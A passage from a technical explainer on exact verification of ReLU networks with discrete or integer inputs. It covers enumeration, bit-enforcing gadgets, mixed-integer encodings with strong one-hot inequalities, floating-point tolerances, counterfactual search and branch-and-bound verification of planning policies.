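Discrete inputs can also make a query much easier. If m discrete inputs have k₁, …, k_m possible values, there are K = k₁ × … × k_m combinations. Fixing each combination gives K continuous queries, and the property holds if all of them are unsatisfiable. If the network has no continuous inputs, each query is just one run of the network. Twelve yes/no flags need 4,096 runs, even for a network with a million ReLUs, while a continuous query on a network of that size might never finish.

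Fixing the discrete inputs also fixes every ReLU that depends only on them. In the network y = |x₁ − x₂| + x₃ + |n − 1.5| + 0.2t, x₁, x₂ and x₃ encode one of three categories and n takes four values, so there are twelve combinations of discrete inputs. For each combination, y is a linear function of t, and the verifier has no ReLUs to split.

The developers of the *ACAS Xu* prototype built this kind of enumeration into the system. Katz and colleagues describe 45 networks with only continuous inputs, one for each combination of five previous advisories and nine values of the time until vertical separation is lost. They checked all 45 for one of several properties, which limits the score for "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft is distant and much slower.

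K grows quickly because it is a product. In the census data, class of worker and weekly working hours alone have 9 × 99 = 891 combinations, and ten more flags would raise the number to 912,384. A single integer input can also have too many values to enumerate. An amount of money stored as a 32-bit number has about 4.3 billion possible values, even though two short numbers are enough to specify its range.

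The property may allow far fewer combinations than the data do. With eight categorical inputs of ten values each, K is 100 million. A robustness query that lets at most one category differ from a person's record allows only 1 + 8 × 9 = 73 combinations, and one that lets up to two differ allows 2,341.

### Enforcing a bit with a ReLU

If K is too large to enumerate and the verifier accepts only boxes, the user can still require an input to be 0 or 1 by extending the network. For x between 0 and 1, let

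g(x) = x − max(2x − 1, 0).

If x is at most 1/2, the ReLU is 0 and g(x) = x. If x is at least 1/2, the ReLU is 2x − 1 and g(x) = 1 − x. So g(x) = min(x, 1 − x), the distance from x to the nearest bit, which is 0 only at x = 0 and x = 1. The user makes g(x) an extra output and adds g(x) = 0 to the output condition. Sälzer and Lange's exact expression, max(1/2 − x, 0) + max(x − 1/2, 0) − 1/2, is the negative of g and uses two unstable ReLUs instead of one.

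This small subnetwork, called a gadget in complexity theory, also works for longer codes. A one-hot code needs a gadget for each entry and one more output for the sum of the entries, which must equal 1. To encode an integer n between 0 and 3, the user writes it as b₀ + 2b₁, makes the binary digits b₀ and b₁ the inputs, adds a gadget for each, and places a linear layer in front of the network to compute n.

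The gadget makes the query exact, but it doesn't tighten the relaxation. The ReLU's input z = 2x − 1 lies between −1 and 1, so the triangle relaxation's upper bound on its output r is (z + 1)/2, which equals x. Setting r = x also satisfies the two lower bounds and makes the relaxed gadget x − r equal to 0. The condition g(x) = 0 therefore excludes no value of x until the verifier splits the ReLU. As with the simplex, no other convex relaxation would exclude any values either.

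Splitting the ReLU recovers the bit. When x ≤ 1/2, the gadget equals x, so the output condition forces x = 0. When x ≥ 1/2, it equals 1 − x, so the condition forces x = 1. With n gadgets there can be 2ⁿ cases, as many as from branching on the bits directly. The rule for choosing which ReLU to split next may leave the gadgets until late in the search, and their conditions have no effect until then. Even after the split, the verifier must use the output condition to restrict the input. A linear program does this automatically, but a method that only passes bounds forward from inputs to outputs still allows any x between 0 and 1/2 in the first case.

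Some tools accept only one inequality on the output. In that case the gadgets can act as a penalty. Suppose that a violation means y ≥ c, and that changing any one bit input by an amount d changes y by at most M·d. The user then asks whether

y − M(g(x₁) + … + g(xₙ)) ≥ c

for some x in the box. Rounding every xᵢ to its nearest bit changes y by at most M(g(x₁) + … + g(xₙ)), so any solution rounds to a legal input with y ≥ c. Conversely, the penalty is 0 at every legal input. The new query therefore has the same answer as the original one. The user needs a guaranteed value of M, however, and for a deep network the provable value may be very large.

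Solvers that use floating-point arithmetic usually allow small constraint violations. If a solver accepts any g(x) up to a tolerance e below 1/2, it admits every x within e of 0 or 1. As with any relaxation, an "unsatisfiable" result remains valid, but a counterexample may be spurious. In the subset-sum example, a tolerance of 0.05 admits x₄ = 20/21, and the solver would report that the weights can add up to 20. If one weight were a billion and b were one less, a tolerance of just over one billionth would be enough to cause the same error.

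### How the input domain affects additive models

In *Additive Models Explained*, Bassan, Moshkovitz and Katz (2025) compared discrete and continuous inputs for a simpler class of models. A generalised additive model passes each input through its own function, adds the results and classifies by whether the sum reaches a threshold. The functions may be splines (smoothly joined polynomials), small neural networks or ensembles of decision trees. One problem they studied, a verification query, is whether the classification can change when some inputs are fixed and the rest vary freely.

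If each input has a short list of possible values, this problem takes polynomial time whichever functions the model uses. The smallest sum is the sum of each function's smallest value, so a verifier can treat the inputs separately. Eight inputs with ten values each need 80 evaluations instead of 100 million. If the inputs are continuous, or are integers from a range too long to list, the problem is coNP-hard for models built from neural networks or tree ensembles.

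Bassan and colleagues found that, for models built from splines, determining whether a given input can ever affect the classification takes polynomial time with continuous inputs but is coNP-complete with discrete ones. The input matters only if the functions of the other inputs can add up to a value close enough to the threshold. With continuous inputs, their sum takes every value between its minimum and maximum, so it is enough to know those two numbers. With discrete inputs, there are gaps between the possible sums, so the algorithm has to determine whether any sum falls in the required range, as in the subset sum problem.

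Bassan and colleagues report no comparable differences for ordinary neural networks. The 3SAT construction shows why limiting each input to a few values doesn't help with these networks. Each input has only two values, but the network can combine inputs in ways that prevent an algorithm from treating them separately.

### Worst cases and actual solvers

NP-completeness concerns the hardest queries of each length, and a particular trained network may be much easier to verify. Katz and colleagues tested networks with 300 ReLUs each, which gives 2³⁰⁰ combinations of phases. They found that a simple encoding with one "or" per ReLU led to exponential growth in practice and worked only for very small networks. Reluplex could leave many ReLUs unsplit, which reduced the search by a factor of ten or more, and it proved several properties of the 300-ReLU networks. Reluplex dates from 2017, but current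 branch-and-bound verifiers also depend on discarding many cases at once.

K is also an upper limit on the number of continuous queries. If the relaxed query is unsatisfiable, one query covers all K combinations. Otherwise the verifier may have to fix only some of the discrete values. In the example with three categories and four values of n, proving that y is at least 1.4 takes four cases instead of twelve. If x₁ = 1, the first category is certain and |x₁ − x₂| + x₃ equals 1. If x₁ = 0, it reduces to x₂ + x₃, which also equals 1 everywhere on that part of the simplex. The verifier also splits n into [0, 1] and [2, 3], and |n − 1.5| is at least 0.5 on both intervals. In all four cases y is therefore at least 1.5, without the verifier fixing n or choosing between the second and third categories.

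## Mixed-integer programming with discrete inputs

A mixed-integer linear program can express a query over legal codes directly. It already uses an integer variable δ for the phase of each unstable ReLU. Discrete inputs add more integer variables, and the solver determines which combinations to examine.

### The complete program

The program for a network with mixed inputs contains:

- a real variable with a lower and an upper bound for each continuous input;
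- a whole-number variable n with a ≤ n ≤ b for each integer input;
- binary variables x₁, …, x_k with x₁ + … + x_k = 1 for each one-hot group;
- linear equations that compute each ReLU's argument z from the previous layer;
- a binary variable δ for each unstable ReLU, with the constraints r ≥ 0, r ≥ z, r ≤ uδ and r ≤ z − l(1 − δ), where l and u are bounds on z;
- the condition on the outputs, either as more constraints or as a quantity to minimise or maximise.

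The two constraints with δ are "big-M" constraints, where M is a number large enough that a constraint has no effect when δ switches it off. Here M is u in one constraint and −l in the other.

Other encodings need only small additions. *Scaling Guarantees for Nearest Counterfactual Explanations* (Mohammadi, Karimi and colleagues, 2020) uses a thermometer encoding for ordered levels, with binary variables that satisfy x₁ ≥ x₂ ≥ … ≥ x_k. If the network expects a rescaled integer, one more linear equation rescales it. The program can also include constraints that link inputs to each other, which a box cannot express. For example, age ≥ 16·x_married excludes married people under 16.

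For the example network y = |x₁ − x₂| + x₃ + |n − 1.5| + 0.2t, the program has three binary variables for the category, one integer variable n, one real variable t, and four binary variables for the unstable ReLUs.

### What the solver branches on

A mixed-integer solver starts by dropping the whole-number requirements and solving the linear program that remains. In the example, this gives the earlier spurious counterexample x = (1/2, 1/2, 0), n = 1.5, t = 0, with y = 0. The solver rejects it because three values that should be whole numbers are fractional, and then branches on one of them.

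If the solver branches first on n, into n ≤ 1 and n ≥ 2, and then on x₁, it reaches the same four cases that proved y ≥ 1.4 earlier and completes the proof after seven linear programs.

The solver branches on a fractional δ in the same way, so discrete inputs need no new algorithm. Each kind of branching can also reduce the branching needed on the other. For example, when n ≤ 1, the argument n − 1.5 is always negative, so two ReLUs become stable. Setting x₁ = 1 forces every other entry in its group to 0, but setting x₁ = 0 is weaker because it excludes only one category. For a group with a hundred categories, a solver can instead set a different half of the entries to 0 in each branch.

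### One neuron over three categories

The solver can discard a case only if the linear program's bound rules out a violation, so looser constraints mean more branching. Consider a single neuron fed by a one-hot group:

r = max(2x₁ + 3x₂ − x₃ − 1, 0).

The ReLU's argument z is 1, 2 and −2 for the three categories, so its correct output r is 1, 2 and 0. When δ may be fractional, the big-M constraints allow r to be as large as u(z − l)/(u − l), the upper edge of the triangle relaxation. The table shows how much this allows at category 1.

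| Upper bound on r | l | u | Value at category 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triangle, x anywhere in the box | −2 | 4 | 2 |
| Triangle, x in the simplex | −2 | 2 | 1.5 |
| Interpolation between the codes, x₁ + 2x₂ | – | – | 1 |

The simplex tightens the triangle because l and u are then the smallest and largest arguments at legal codes. The resulting bound is still too high for category 1 because it depends only on z. The mixture (0, 3/4, 1/4) also has z = 1, so the bound is the same for both. Interpolating between the outputs for categories 2 and 3 gives 1.5 for this mixture. Interpolation gives exactly 1 for category 1 because it uses the individual entries of x.

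### Strong inequalities for one-hot inputs

Anderson and colleagues derived constraints that achieve this precision for a ReLU fed by any number of one-hot groups. For a single group, sort the categories so that w₁ ≤ w₂ ≤ … ≤ w_k, and let b be the neuron's constant. For each category J, the upper bound is

r ≤ (w_J + b)δ + the sum of (w_j − w_J)x_j over all j > J.

If there are several groups, each contributes its own w_Jδ and its own sum, J is chosen separately for each group, and bδ appears once. The lower bounds remain r ≥ 0 and r ≥ z.

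The inequalities follow from reading a fractional x as a mixture of codes, with δ as the share of the mixture in which the ReLU is active. Let β_j be the part of x_j that belongs to the active share. Each β_j lies between 0 and x_j, and the β_j sum to δ. Only the active share contributes to the output, so r is the sum of the w_jβ_j plus bδ. For any J, the sum of the w_jβ_j equals w_Jδ plus the sum of the (w_j − w_J)β_j. In this last sum, terms with w_j < w_J are at most 0, and terms with w_j > w_J are at most (w_j − w_J)x_j, which gives the inequality.

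In the example, the sorted order is category 3, category 1, category 2, and the three inequalities are

r ≤ 3x₁ + 4x₂ − 2δ, r ≤ x₂ + δ, r ≤ 2δ.

The first and last inequalities are the big-M constraints with simplex bounds. On their own, they allow r = 1.5 at category 1, with δ = 3/4. The middle inequality is new and reduces to r ≤ δ at category 1, so r can't exceed 1.

Ten groups with ten categories each have 10 billion such inequalities, too many to list. The solver therefore starts with the big-M constraints and adds others only when its current solution violates them. To find the most violated one, it adds up the entries of x in each group, from the largest weight down, until the total reaches δ at some category J. For x = (1, 0, 0), δ = 3/4 and r = 1.5, the total is 0 after category 2 and 1 after category 1, so J is category 1. The resulting inequality, r ≤ x₂ + δ, limits r to 3/4, which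 excludes the current solution. Once the weights are sorted, ten groups of ten require at most 100 additions.

Anderson and colleagues call a formulation "ideal" if δ is a whole number at every corner of the linear program's feasible set. If a linear program has an optimal solution, it has one at a corner, so optimising a linear function over one such neuron requires no branching on δ. The property holds for each neuron separately but is usually lost when a program combines many neurons.

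The formulation is ideal over the whole simplex, which includes points between the codes, so a corner can still have fractional inputs. In the example, x = (2/3, 0, 1/3) with r = 0 and δ = 0 is a corner because z is 0 there. The program must therefore still require x to be binary. For the codes alone, the upper bounds on r are as tight as linear inequalities can be, but the lower bounds are not. At x = (1/2, 0, 1/2), the lower bounds allow r = 0, while interpolating between the values of r at the codes gives 1/2.

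A continuous input t between L and U fits the same scheme. It equals L(1 − s) + Us for some s between 0 and 1, so the pair (1 − s, s) acts as a group with two entries. Neurons in deeper layers receive the outputs of other ReLUs, which have only interval bounds, so the one-hot structure directly tightens the constraints only in the first hidden layer.

### Neurons that need no binary variable

A neuron fed by a single one-hot group does not need δ at all. At the code of category j its argument is w_j + b, so on every legal input

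r = max(w₁ + b, 0)x₁ + … + max(w_k + b, 0)x_k.

The maxima are constants, so the neuron becomes linear. Anderson and colleagues point out that this case has a small ideal formulation. Their paper's formula instead has terms max(0, w_jx_j + b), and it is correct only if b is not positive.

In the example network, the formula replaces max(x₁ − x₂, 0) with x₁ and max(x₂ − x₁, 0) with x₂. The expression |x₁ − x₂| + x₃ then becomes x₁ + x₂ + x₃, which is always 1. The first linear program gives a minimum of 1 instead of 0, and splitting n raises it to 1.5. The proof takes three linear programs instead of seven, and the solver never branches on the category.

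The same substitution works for an integer input with few values. The user writes n as v₁ + 2v₂ + 3v₃, where v₀, v₁, v₂ and v₃ form a one-hot group, and replaces |n − 1.5| with 1.5v₀ + 0.5v₁ + 0.5v₂ + 1.5v₃. This sum is never below 0.5, so a single linear program proves the property. The gain comes from replacing the ReLUs with their values at the codes, not from the one-hot code itself.

This shortcut no longer works with a continuous input. Suppose the three-category neuron also receives −2t, with t between 0 and 1. The ReLU is always active for category 2 and always inactive for category 3, but for category 1 its argument is 1 − 2t, which changes sign at t = 1/2. The correct output there is 0, but the strong inequalities also allow 0.5, halfway between the outputs at t = 0 and t = 1. No linear inequality can exclude this point without also excluding a correct output, so the solver needs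 δ.

If several one-hot groups and no continuous inputs feed the neuron, its output depends on the combination of categories, and the simple formula no longer applies. The solver can still treat δ as continuous if it keeps adding violated strong inequalities. Once every entry of x is 0 or 1, these inequalities allow only the correct value of r. The big-M constraints alone can also allow incorrect values, such as the value of 1.5 at category 1.

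### Computational results on images

Anderson and colleagues tested the box version of their inequalities on networks that classify handwritten digits. Each network had 676 ReLUs in a convolutional layer and 16 in a later layer. The second network's training penalised large weights. They ran 100 queries per network, each limited to 1,800 seconds, to determine whether changing every pixel by up to 0.1, on a scale from 0 to 1, could make a randomly chosen wrong digit score higher than the correct one. The average times in the table are shifted geometric means, which reduce the influence of a few very long runs.

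| Constraints for each ReLU | Standard training | Training with a weight penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Big-M plus violated strong inequalities | 174 s | 9 s |
| Big-M plus the solver's own additional inequalities | 1,233 s | 435 s |
| Big-M alone | 1,800 s | 1,646 s |
| Separate copies of the neuron's inputs for each phase | 890 s | 1,120 s |

For one neuron, the last formulation is as tight as the strong inequalities, but the copies make the program much larger. With standard training, the ordinary big-M method failed to finish 79 of the 100 queries. The weight penalty helped partly because it made 73.1% of the ReLUs stable on average, compared with 27.8% for the first network.

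The inputs in these experiments were all images with each pixel value bounded by an interval, not one-hot vectors. The results show that adding strong inequalities on demand can save a lot of time, but they don't measure the gain from the one-hot version. That gain may be smaller in a deep network, because the one-hot inequalities apply only to the first hidden layer.

### Searching for the nearest counterfactual

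Researchers have used exact solvers on mixed tabular data to find counterfactual explanations. If a model rejects a person's loan application, the nearest counterfactual is the most similar record that the model would accept. Finding this record is an optimisation problem, but a series of verification queries can solve it. Each query checks whether any legal record within distance d of the person's record receives the other decision.

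*Model-Agnostic Counterfactual Explanations for Consequential Decisions* (Karimi, Barthe and colleagues, 2019) gives these queries to an SMT solver and halves the range of possible distances after each answer. For each query, the solver either finds a counterfactual within distance d or proves that none exists. If distances are scaled between 0 and 1, ten queries determine the nearest counterfactual's distance to within 0.001.

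The distance has to combine different kinds of input. Karimi and colleagues divide a numerical or ordinal change by the input's range and count any change of category as 1. They combine the number of changed inputs, the average change and the largest change, using weights that the user chooses. In a MILP, the distance for a categorical input is 1 − x_c, where c is the person's current category. If the example network's three inputs have equal weight, a limit of 0.3 on the average distance rules out any change of category, which would add 1/3, but allows n to change by two steps, which adds 2/9.

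Mohammadi and colleagues report that the SMT approach may never finish for a network with as few as 20 neurons. They compared it with three alternatives. The first uses linear programs to find stable ReLUs and removes their "or" conditions from the SMT formula. The second uses a MILP instead of the SMT solver and searches at gradually increasing distances. A small distance restricts the inputs, which tightens the bounds and makes more ReLUs stable. The third solves a single MILP that minimises the distance directly.

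The main comparison used networks with two layers of 10 ReLUs and data on income (51 inputs), reoffending (7 inputs) and credit (20 inputs). Mohammadi and colleagues tested 500 instances in each setting. In their plots, the MILP methods run much faster than the original SMT method and find counterfactuals at similar distances. Where some methods timed out, the plots include only the instances that every method finished, so the real difference in run time is probably larger. The MILP methods also found counterfactuals under Euclidean distance on the income and credit data, where both SMT-based methods failed.

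The gradient-based method DiCE was slower than the direct MILP on these small networks, returned counterfactuals farther from the original inputs, and found none for 2 of the 500 income records. DiCE scaled better to larger networks, but its counterfactuals were still farther away. These experiments show that exact search over mixed inputs is practical for small tabular models. However, a network with 20 ReLUs is much smaller than the digit classifiers above, and the comparison with DiCE dates from 2020.

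The same encoding serves fairness queries, which put two copies of the network into one program.

### Reducing the number of binary variables

Recent work on MILP verification has mostly tried to reduce the number of binary variables for ReLUs. Tighter bounds make the program smaller because they show that more ReLUs are stable, and a stable ReLU needs no binary variable. *Bound Tightening using Rolling-Horizon Decomposition for Neural Network Verification* (Zhao, Hijazi and colleagues, 2024) computes the bounds on each ReLU's argument by solving small MILPs that cover only a few layers at a time. On a benchmark of digit classifiers with about 756 ReLUs on average, this left 102 unstable, compared with 269 for α-CROWN, a strong bound-propagation method. The computation was heavy, using 512 processor threads and up to 30 seconds for each small MILP. For a network with discrete inputs, the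 MILPs that start at the input layer could keep those inputs as integer variables, so the bounds would not have to cover points between codes.

Xu, Zhang and Du (2026), in *SART*, show that some unstable ReLUs need no binary variable. When the solver minimises the output and a ReLU in the last hidden layer has a positive output weight, any r above max(z, 0) would only increase the output, so the constraints r ≥ 0 and r ≥ z are enough. A ReLU with a negative output weight still needs δ. When the solver maximises the output, the ReLUs with positive weights need δ instead. Computing both bounds therefore takes half as many binary variables for the last hidden layer. Xu and colleagues prove that no such saving is possible in earlier layers unless P = NP, but their verifier treats each earlier layer as the last one while computing its bounds.

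They report that the encoding alone reduced verification time by up to 34.4% compared with a standard MILP. The full verifier was up to 58.3% faster than MIPVerify, an established MILP verifier, and up to 66.7% faster than β-CROWN, which uses branch and bound with bound propagation. They define the verification problem with continuous input perturbations, and the method does not change the variables for discrete inputs. In the example network, every output weight is positive, so minimising y needs no binary variables for ReLUs, but x and n must still be whole numbers.

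MILPs that combine trained models with integer variables are also common outside verification. *Conformal Mixed-Integer Constraint Learning with Feasibility Guarantees* (Ovalle, Biegler and colleagues, 2025) studies planning and design problems in which a trained model stands in for an unknown constraint and the decisions may be continuous or integer. The main difficulty is that the optimiser tends to find solutions where the model is wrong about the real system, a risk the paper limits with a probabilistic guarantee. Verification doesn't need this guarantee because it concerns the network itself, but it does need the solver's arithmetic to be reliable.

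### Tolerances and rounded witnesses

MILP solvers use floating-point numbers and accept a value as an integer if it is close enough to one. In Gurobi, which was used for most of the MILP results above, the default integrality tolerance is 10⁻⁵. Big-M constraints can magnify this error. If u is 10⁴ and δ is 10⁻⁵, the solver treats δ as 0, but the constraint r ≤ uδ allows r to be as large as 0.1. Later layers can enlarge the error further.

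One-hot inputs can produce such large bounds unnecessarily. For example, a neuron might be fed by a group of 1,000 categories, half with weight 20 and half with weight −20. Over the box, its argument ranges from −10,000 to 10,000. For a category with weight −20, the correct output is 0, but the tolerance allows an output of 0.1. Simplex bounds reduce the range to between −20 and 20, and the possible error falls to 0.0002. If the group is the neuron's only input, the linear formula without δ removes this source of error. Mohammadi and colleagues warn that including input normalisation in the MILP may also make it slower and less numerically stable.

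The user can check a solver's counterexample by rounding its discrete inputs to legal codes and running the actual network on the result. If the output violates the property, the violation is confirmed, however inaccurate the solver was. If the output satisfies the property, the continuous values may no longer suit the rounded discrete ones, so the user can fix the discrete inputs and solve for the continuous ones. If that query is unsatisfiable, the user can add a constraint that excludes this combination of discrete inputs and continue the search. For m one-hot groups, the constraint requires the m entries that are 1 in this combination to sum to at most m − 1.

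This check cannot confirm an "unsatisfiable" verdict, which comes with no witness. The integrality tolerance cannot make the solver miss a violation, but rounding errors in the solver's floating-point bound calculations can make it discard a case that contains one. Mohammadi and colleagues saw signs of this on larger networks, where their MILP methods sometimes found no counterfactual, or found one farther away than necessary, although in theory these methods always return the nearest. They attributed this to numerical instability in the solver but did not analyse it further.

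They suggest comparing the results of their two MILP methods, which can reveal an error but cannot prove that there is none. Users can also prove a slightly stronger property, such as y ≥ 1.41 instead of y ≥ 1.4. This helps only if the total numerical error is below 0.01, so they need a guaranteed bound on that error. SMT solvers such as Z3 avoid the problem by calculating with exact fractions, but they can be much slower, as Mohammadi and colleagues found.

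## Enumerating and splitting discrete inputs around a continuous verifier

A verifier that accepts only continuous inputs can still give exact results for discrete inputs if the user handles the discrete values outside the verifier. With enumeration, the user runs the verifier once for every combination of discrete values. Branch and bound on the inputs starts from the relaxed query and narrows the range of a discrete input only after the verifier returns a spurious counterexample.

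### Fixing every discrete value

Let c be the vector of all discrete codes and t the vector of continuous inputs. Before applying its ReLUs, the first layer computes

z = Ac + Bt + b.

For a fixed c, the product Ac is constant, so the user can delete the discrete inputs and replace b with b + Ac, leaving an ordinary network with continuous inputs. For example, the neuron max(2x₁ + 3x₂ − x₃ − 2t − 1, 0) becomes max(1 − 2t, 0) for category 1, max(2 − 2t, 0) for category 2 and max(−2 − 2t, 0) for category 3. If t lies between 0 and 1, only category 1 leaves this ReLU unstable.

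Enumeration ensures that every counterexample has legal codes, so the user doesn't have to round anything. It also gives each combination its own verdict, which may show, for example, that a property fails only for self-employed applicants. The runs are independent and can go to different processors. Constraints that link discrete and continuous inputs become simple bounds. For instance, age ≥ 16·x_married becomes age ≥ 16 when x_married is 1.

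Enumeration works best when there are few combinations, or when fixing the discrete inputs makes most ReLUs stable. If each query takes a tenth of a second, a thousand combinations take less than two minutes, but a million take about 28 hours. The run may stop at the first counterexample if the property is false, but verifying a true property requires a separate proof for every combination.

### Enumeration by design in ACAS Xu

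The ACAS Xu prototype has a separate network for each of the 45 combinations of its two discrete inputs, previous advisory and time until loss of vertical separation, so the enumeration happens before training. Verifying a property for one previous advisory takes nine queries, one for each time value, and verifying a property of the whole system takes 45.

The ACAS Xu networks have different weights, so bounds computed for one can't be used for another. In contrast, fixing the discrete inputs of a single trained network produces networks that differ only in the constants of the first layer.

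The time until loss of separation is continuous, but the designers reduced it to nine values. Proofs for all nine networks cover the times in between if the running system always selects one of the networks. If it averaged the scores of two networks instead, the proofs would still cover a property such as "the score for clear of conflict never exceeds a given limit", because the average of two scores within the limit is also within it. They would not cover "clear of conflict never has the best score", because two networks can each give a different turn the best score while their average gives it to clear of conflict.

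### Splitting on fractional values

When there are too many combinations to enumerate, a relaxed query may settle most of them at once. In 2022, Vinzent and colleagues built a branch-and-bound search around Marabou, a verifier for ReLU networks that accepts linear constraints on inputs and outputs.

1. Replace the range of each integer variable with the interval that contains it, and give the relaxed query to Marabou.
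2. If Marabou finds the query unsatisfiable, discard this case.
3. If Marabou returns a violating input whose integer variables all have whole-number values, stop and report it as a real counterexample.
4. Otherwise choose a variable v with a fractional value α. Create one case with v at most ⌊α⌋ (α rounded down) and another with v at least ⌈α⌉ (α rounded up), and return to step 2 with each.

The two new cases leave out only the values strictly between two neighbouring integers, so the split excludes no legal input. Therefore, if every case ends in step 2, the original query is unsatisfiable.

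If the integers are bounded, the search always ends. Each split divides the remaining combinations into two non-empty groups, so there can't be more final cases than combinations. With K combinations, the search makes at most 2K − 1 calls to Marabou, just under twice as many as enumeration. An early call may also take much longer than an enumerated query, because it covers a larger input set and leaves more ReLUs unstable.

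A MILP solver branches on discrete inputs and ReLU phases in one tree. Here the outer search splits only inputs, and Marabou searches over the ReLU phases within each call. The user can run the verifier without modifying it, but this arrangement can repeat work. If a combination of ReLU phases is impossible in one case, it is also impossible in both cases split from it, but a new call has to rederive this.

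Vinzent and colleagues' networks had only integer inputs. Continuous inputs need no change to the procedure, which simply never splits on them.

### Four cases instead of twelve combinations

For the example network y = |x₁ − x₂| + x₃ + |n − 1.5| + 0.2t, this search can follow the same path as a MILP solver. If Marabou first returns the spurious counterexample with n = 1.5, the search can split on n and then on x₁, and prove y ≥ 1.4 in each of the four resulting cases. This takes seven calls to Marabou, compared with twelve for enumeration.

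For such a small network, the reduction in queries is unimportant because the twelve enumerated queries contain no unstable ReLUs. The reduction grows with the range of n. If n ran from 0 to 1,001 and the network contained |n − 500.5| instead of |n − 1.5|, enumeration would need 3,006 queries, while splitting n between 500 and 501 and splitting on x₁ would still leave four cases.

The number of cases also depends on which violating point Marabou returns, because Marabou looks for any violation, not the worst one. If it first returned n = 0.4, the search would split n into n = 0 and n ≥ 1. Only n ≥ 1 would need another split, and the proof would take five cases and nine calls. The choice of variable also affects the count. Separating all three categories before splitting n leads to six cases and eleven calls.

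The search relies on the constraint x₁ + x₂ + x₃ = 1. Without it, the case n ≤ 1, x₁ = 0 contains the point x = (0, 0, 0), n = 1, t = 0, where y is 0.5. The discrete values are all whole numbers, so step 3 accepts the point and the search reports a violation, although x represents no category. Further splitting cannot exclude the point, because no discrete value is fractional. With one-hot inputs, the acceptance test must therefore check that x is a valid one-hot code, not just that its entries are whole numbers.

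Marabou can enforce the sum as a linear constraint. For a verifier that accepts only boxes, the user can instead create one case per category and fix the whole group in each. In the example, three categories and two ranges of n give six cases, still fewer than twelve.

### Planning policies as a source of integer queries

Vinzent and colleagues needed exact answers over integers because they were verifying sequences of decisions made by an action policy, a network that scores each possible action in the current state. The system takes the highest-scoring action. The policy is safe if the system following it can never reach an unsafe state from any allowed start state.

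Policy predicate abstraction groups states using yes/no conditions called predicates, such as "v is at least 3". States that satisfy the same predicates form one abstract state. Starting from the abstract states that contain start states, the algorithm adds a transition from A to A′ whenever the policy's chosen action in some state in A leads to a state in A′. If the algorithm never reaches an abstract state containing an unsafe state, the policy is safe.

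Each possible transition is a verification query. Vinzent and colleagues give an example with two integers x and y between 0 and 5, and an action that lowers x by 1 and is available when x ≥ y. To move from "x ≥ y" to "x < y", the action must start from a state with y ≤ x < y + 1, which for integers means x = y. The relaxed query, which treats x and y as real numbers, also allows x = 1.5 and y = 1. If the network chooses this action only when x − y is between 0.2 and 0.8, the relaxed query is satisfiable even though the transition never occurs. Adding the transition anyway cannot hide a path to an unsafe state, but it can create a false one.

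Predicates of the form "v is at least c" split the range of an integer just as branch and bound does. With few predicates, each abstract state is a large box, and the queries resemble ordinary relaxed ones. If the predicates include every possible threshold, each abstract state contains a single concrete state, and the method becomes enumeration.

### Experiments with five configurations

The experiments covered four planning domains. The start-state counts below come from Vinzent and colleagues, in the technical report on the same work.

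| Domain | Unsafe states | Start states |
|---|---|---|
| Racetrack | The car has hit a wall | 1,000 |
| Blocksworld | All the blocks are on the table | 202 with 6 blocks, 4,139 with 8 |
| 8-puzzle | A certain tile is in a certain position | 4,900 |
| Transport | A truck crosses a bridge with more than one package | Over 11.7 million |

In Blocksworld and the 8-puzzle, a move may fail, and each failure raises a cost counter in the state. Vinzent and colleagues trained three policies for every task, with two hidden layers of 16, 32 or 64 neurons each. They compared five ways of testing transitions, all of which first discarded any that were impossible whatever the policy chose. Each run could use up to 12 hours and 4 GB of memory.

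| Configuration | Relaxed test with Marabou | Exact test over integers |
|---|---|---|
| Base | No | Z3, a general SMT solver |
| Mar+Z3 | Yes | Z3 |
| Mar+Z3(Mar) | Yes | Z3, with some ReLU phases fixed by Marabou's bounds |
| BnB(Mar) | Yes | Branch and bound around Marabou |
| Mar | Yes | None |

Z3 alone finished in only a few settings. Running Marabou first helped, because an unsatisfiable relaxed query makes the exact test unnecessary. Z3 was still too slow for the remaining queries. Fixing ReLU phases sometimes saved a lot of time. The largest improvement came from replacing Z3 with branch and bound for every query that involved the network.

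BnB(Mar) was only slightly slower than Mar, which skips the exact test and so may add false transitions. Vinzent and colleagues had earlier found the same order on Racetrack, with pure relaxation fastest, then branch and bound, then Marabou combined with Z3. They also found that the relaxation alone gave a fairly precise abstraction.

With BnB(Mar), Vinzent and colleagues proved the Blocksworld policies safe once the predicates distinguished every value except those of the cost counters. In the 8-puzzle, they proved 4,839 of the 4,900 abstract start states safe. On Racetrack, they could prove nothing until the predicates distinguished every state, at which point the method had no advantage over enumeration.

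Their enumeration method listed the start states and followed the policy through every possible outcome. It verified each Racetrack policy in less than a second but ran out of memory on every other task. Even 202 start states were too many in Blocksworld, because moves can fail at any step and each failure leads to a different state. The method enumerates whole sequences of states, so its failure doesn't mean that a single query over the same inputs would have too many combinations.

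Run times showed a similar trade-off between the two extremes. Coarse predicates made each query slow because the network's input region was large, while fine predicates produced too many abstract states. For the two Blocksworld tasks that Vinzent and colleagues plotted, run times were shortest with 40% and 56% of all possible predicates.

### How far these results extend

The largest policies had 128 hidden ReLUs, fewer than half the number in one ACAS Xu network. The experiments show that treating integer inputs exactly can take little more computation than relaxing them at this size, but not how the extra computation grows with the network or how many splits a typical query needed.

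The setting also favoured branch and bound. Predicates had usually narrowed the integer ranges before Marabou received a query, so a few splits may have been enough. A single query over the full ranges of many inputs could need far more. The networks also had no one-hot inputs. Some of their integers represented things without a meaningful midpoint, such as the position of a tile on a 3-by-3 board, but each used only one input.

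Z3 is a weak baseline because it isn't specialised for neural networks, and Vinzent and colleagues did not test a MILP solver with integer inputs. Their experiments therefore support choosing Marabou over Z3, but they don't show whether an outer search is better than a single mixed-integer program.

Jain, Cascioli and colleagues (2024) later reported, in *Safety Verification of Tree-Ensemble Policies via Predicate Abstraction*, that the neural policies for the 8-puzzle and Transport never reached the goal. Proofs that these policies are safe remain valid, but a policy that never reaches the goal may be easier to prove safe than one that does. The Blocksworld results are more informative, and Jain and colleagues kept the Blocksworld policies in their own experiments.

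### Choosing the splits automatically

In the 2022 experiments, people supplied the predicates by hand. *Neural Policy Safety Verification via Predicate Abstraction* (Vinzent, Sharma and Hoffmann, 2023) automates the choice. The algorithm starts with no predicates and looks for an abstract path to an unsafe state. It then checks whether the same actions can lead through real states from a start state to an unsafe state. If they cannot, it adds predicates that capture the reason.

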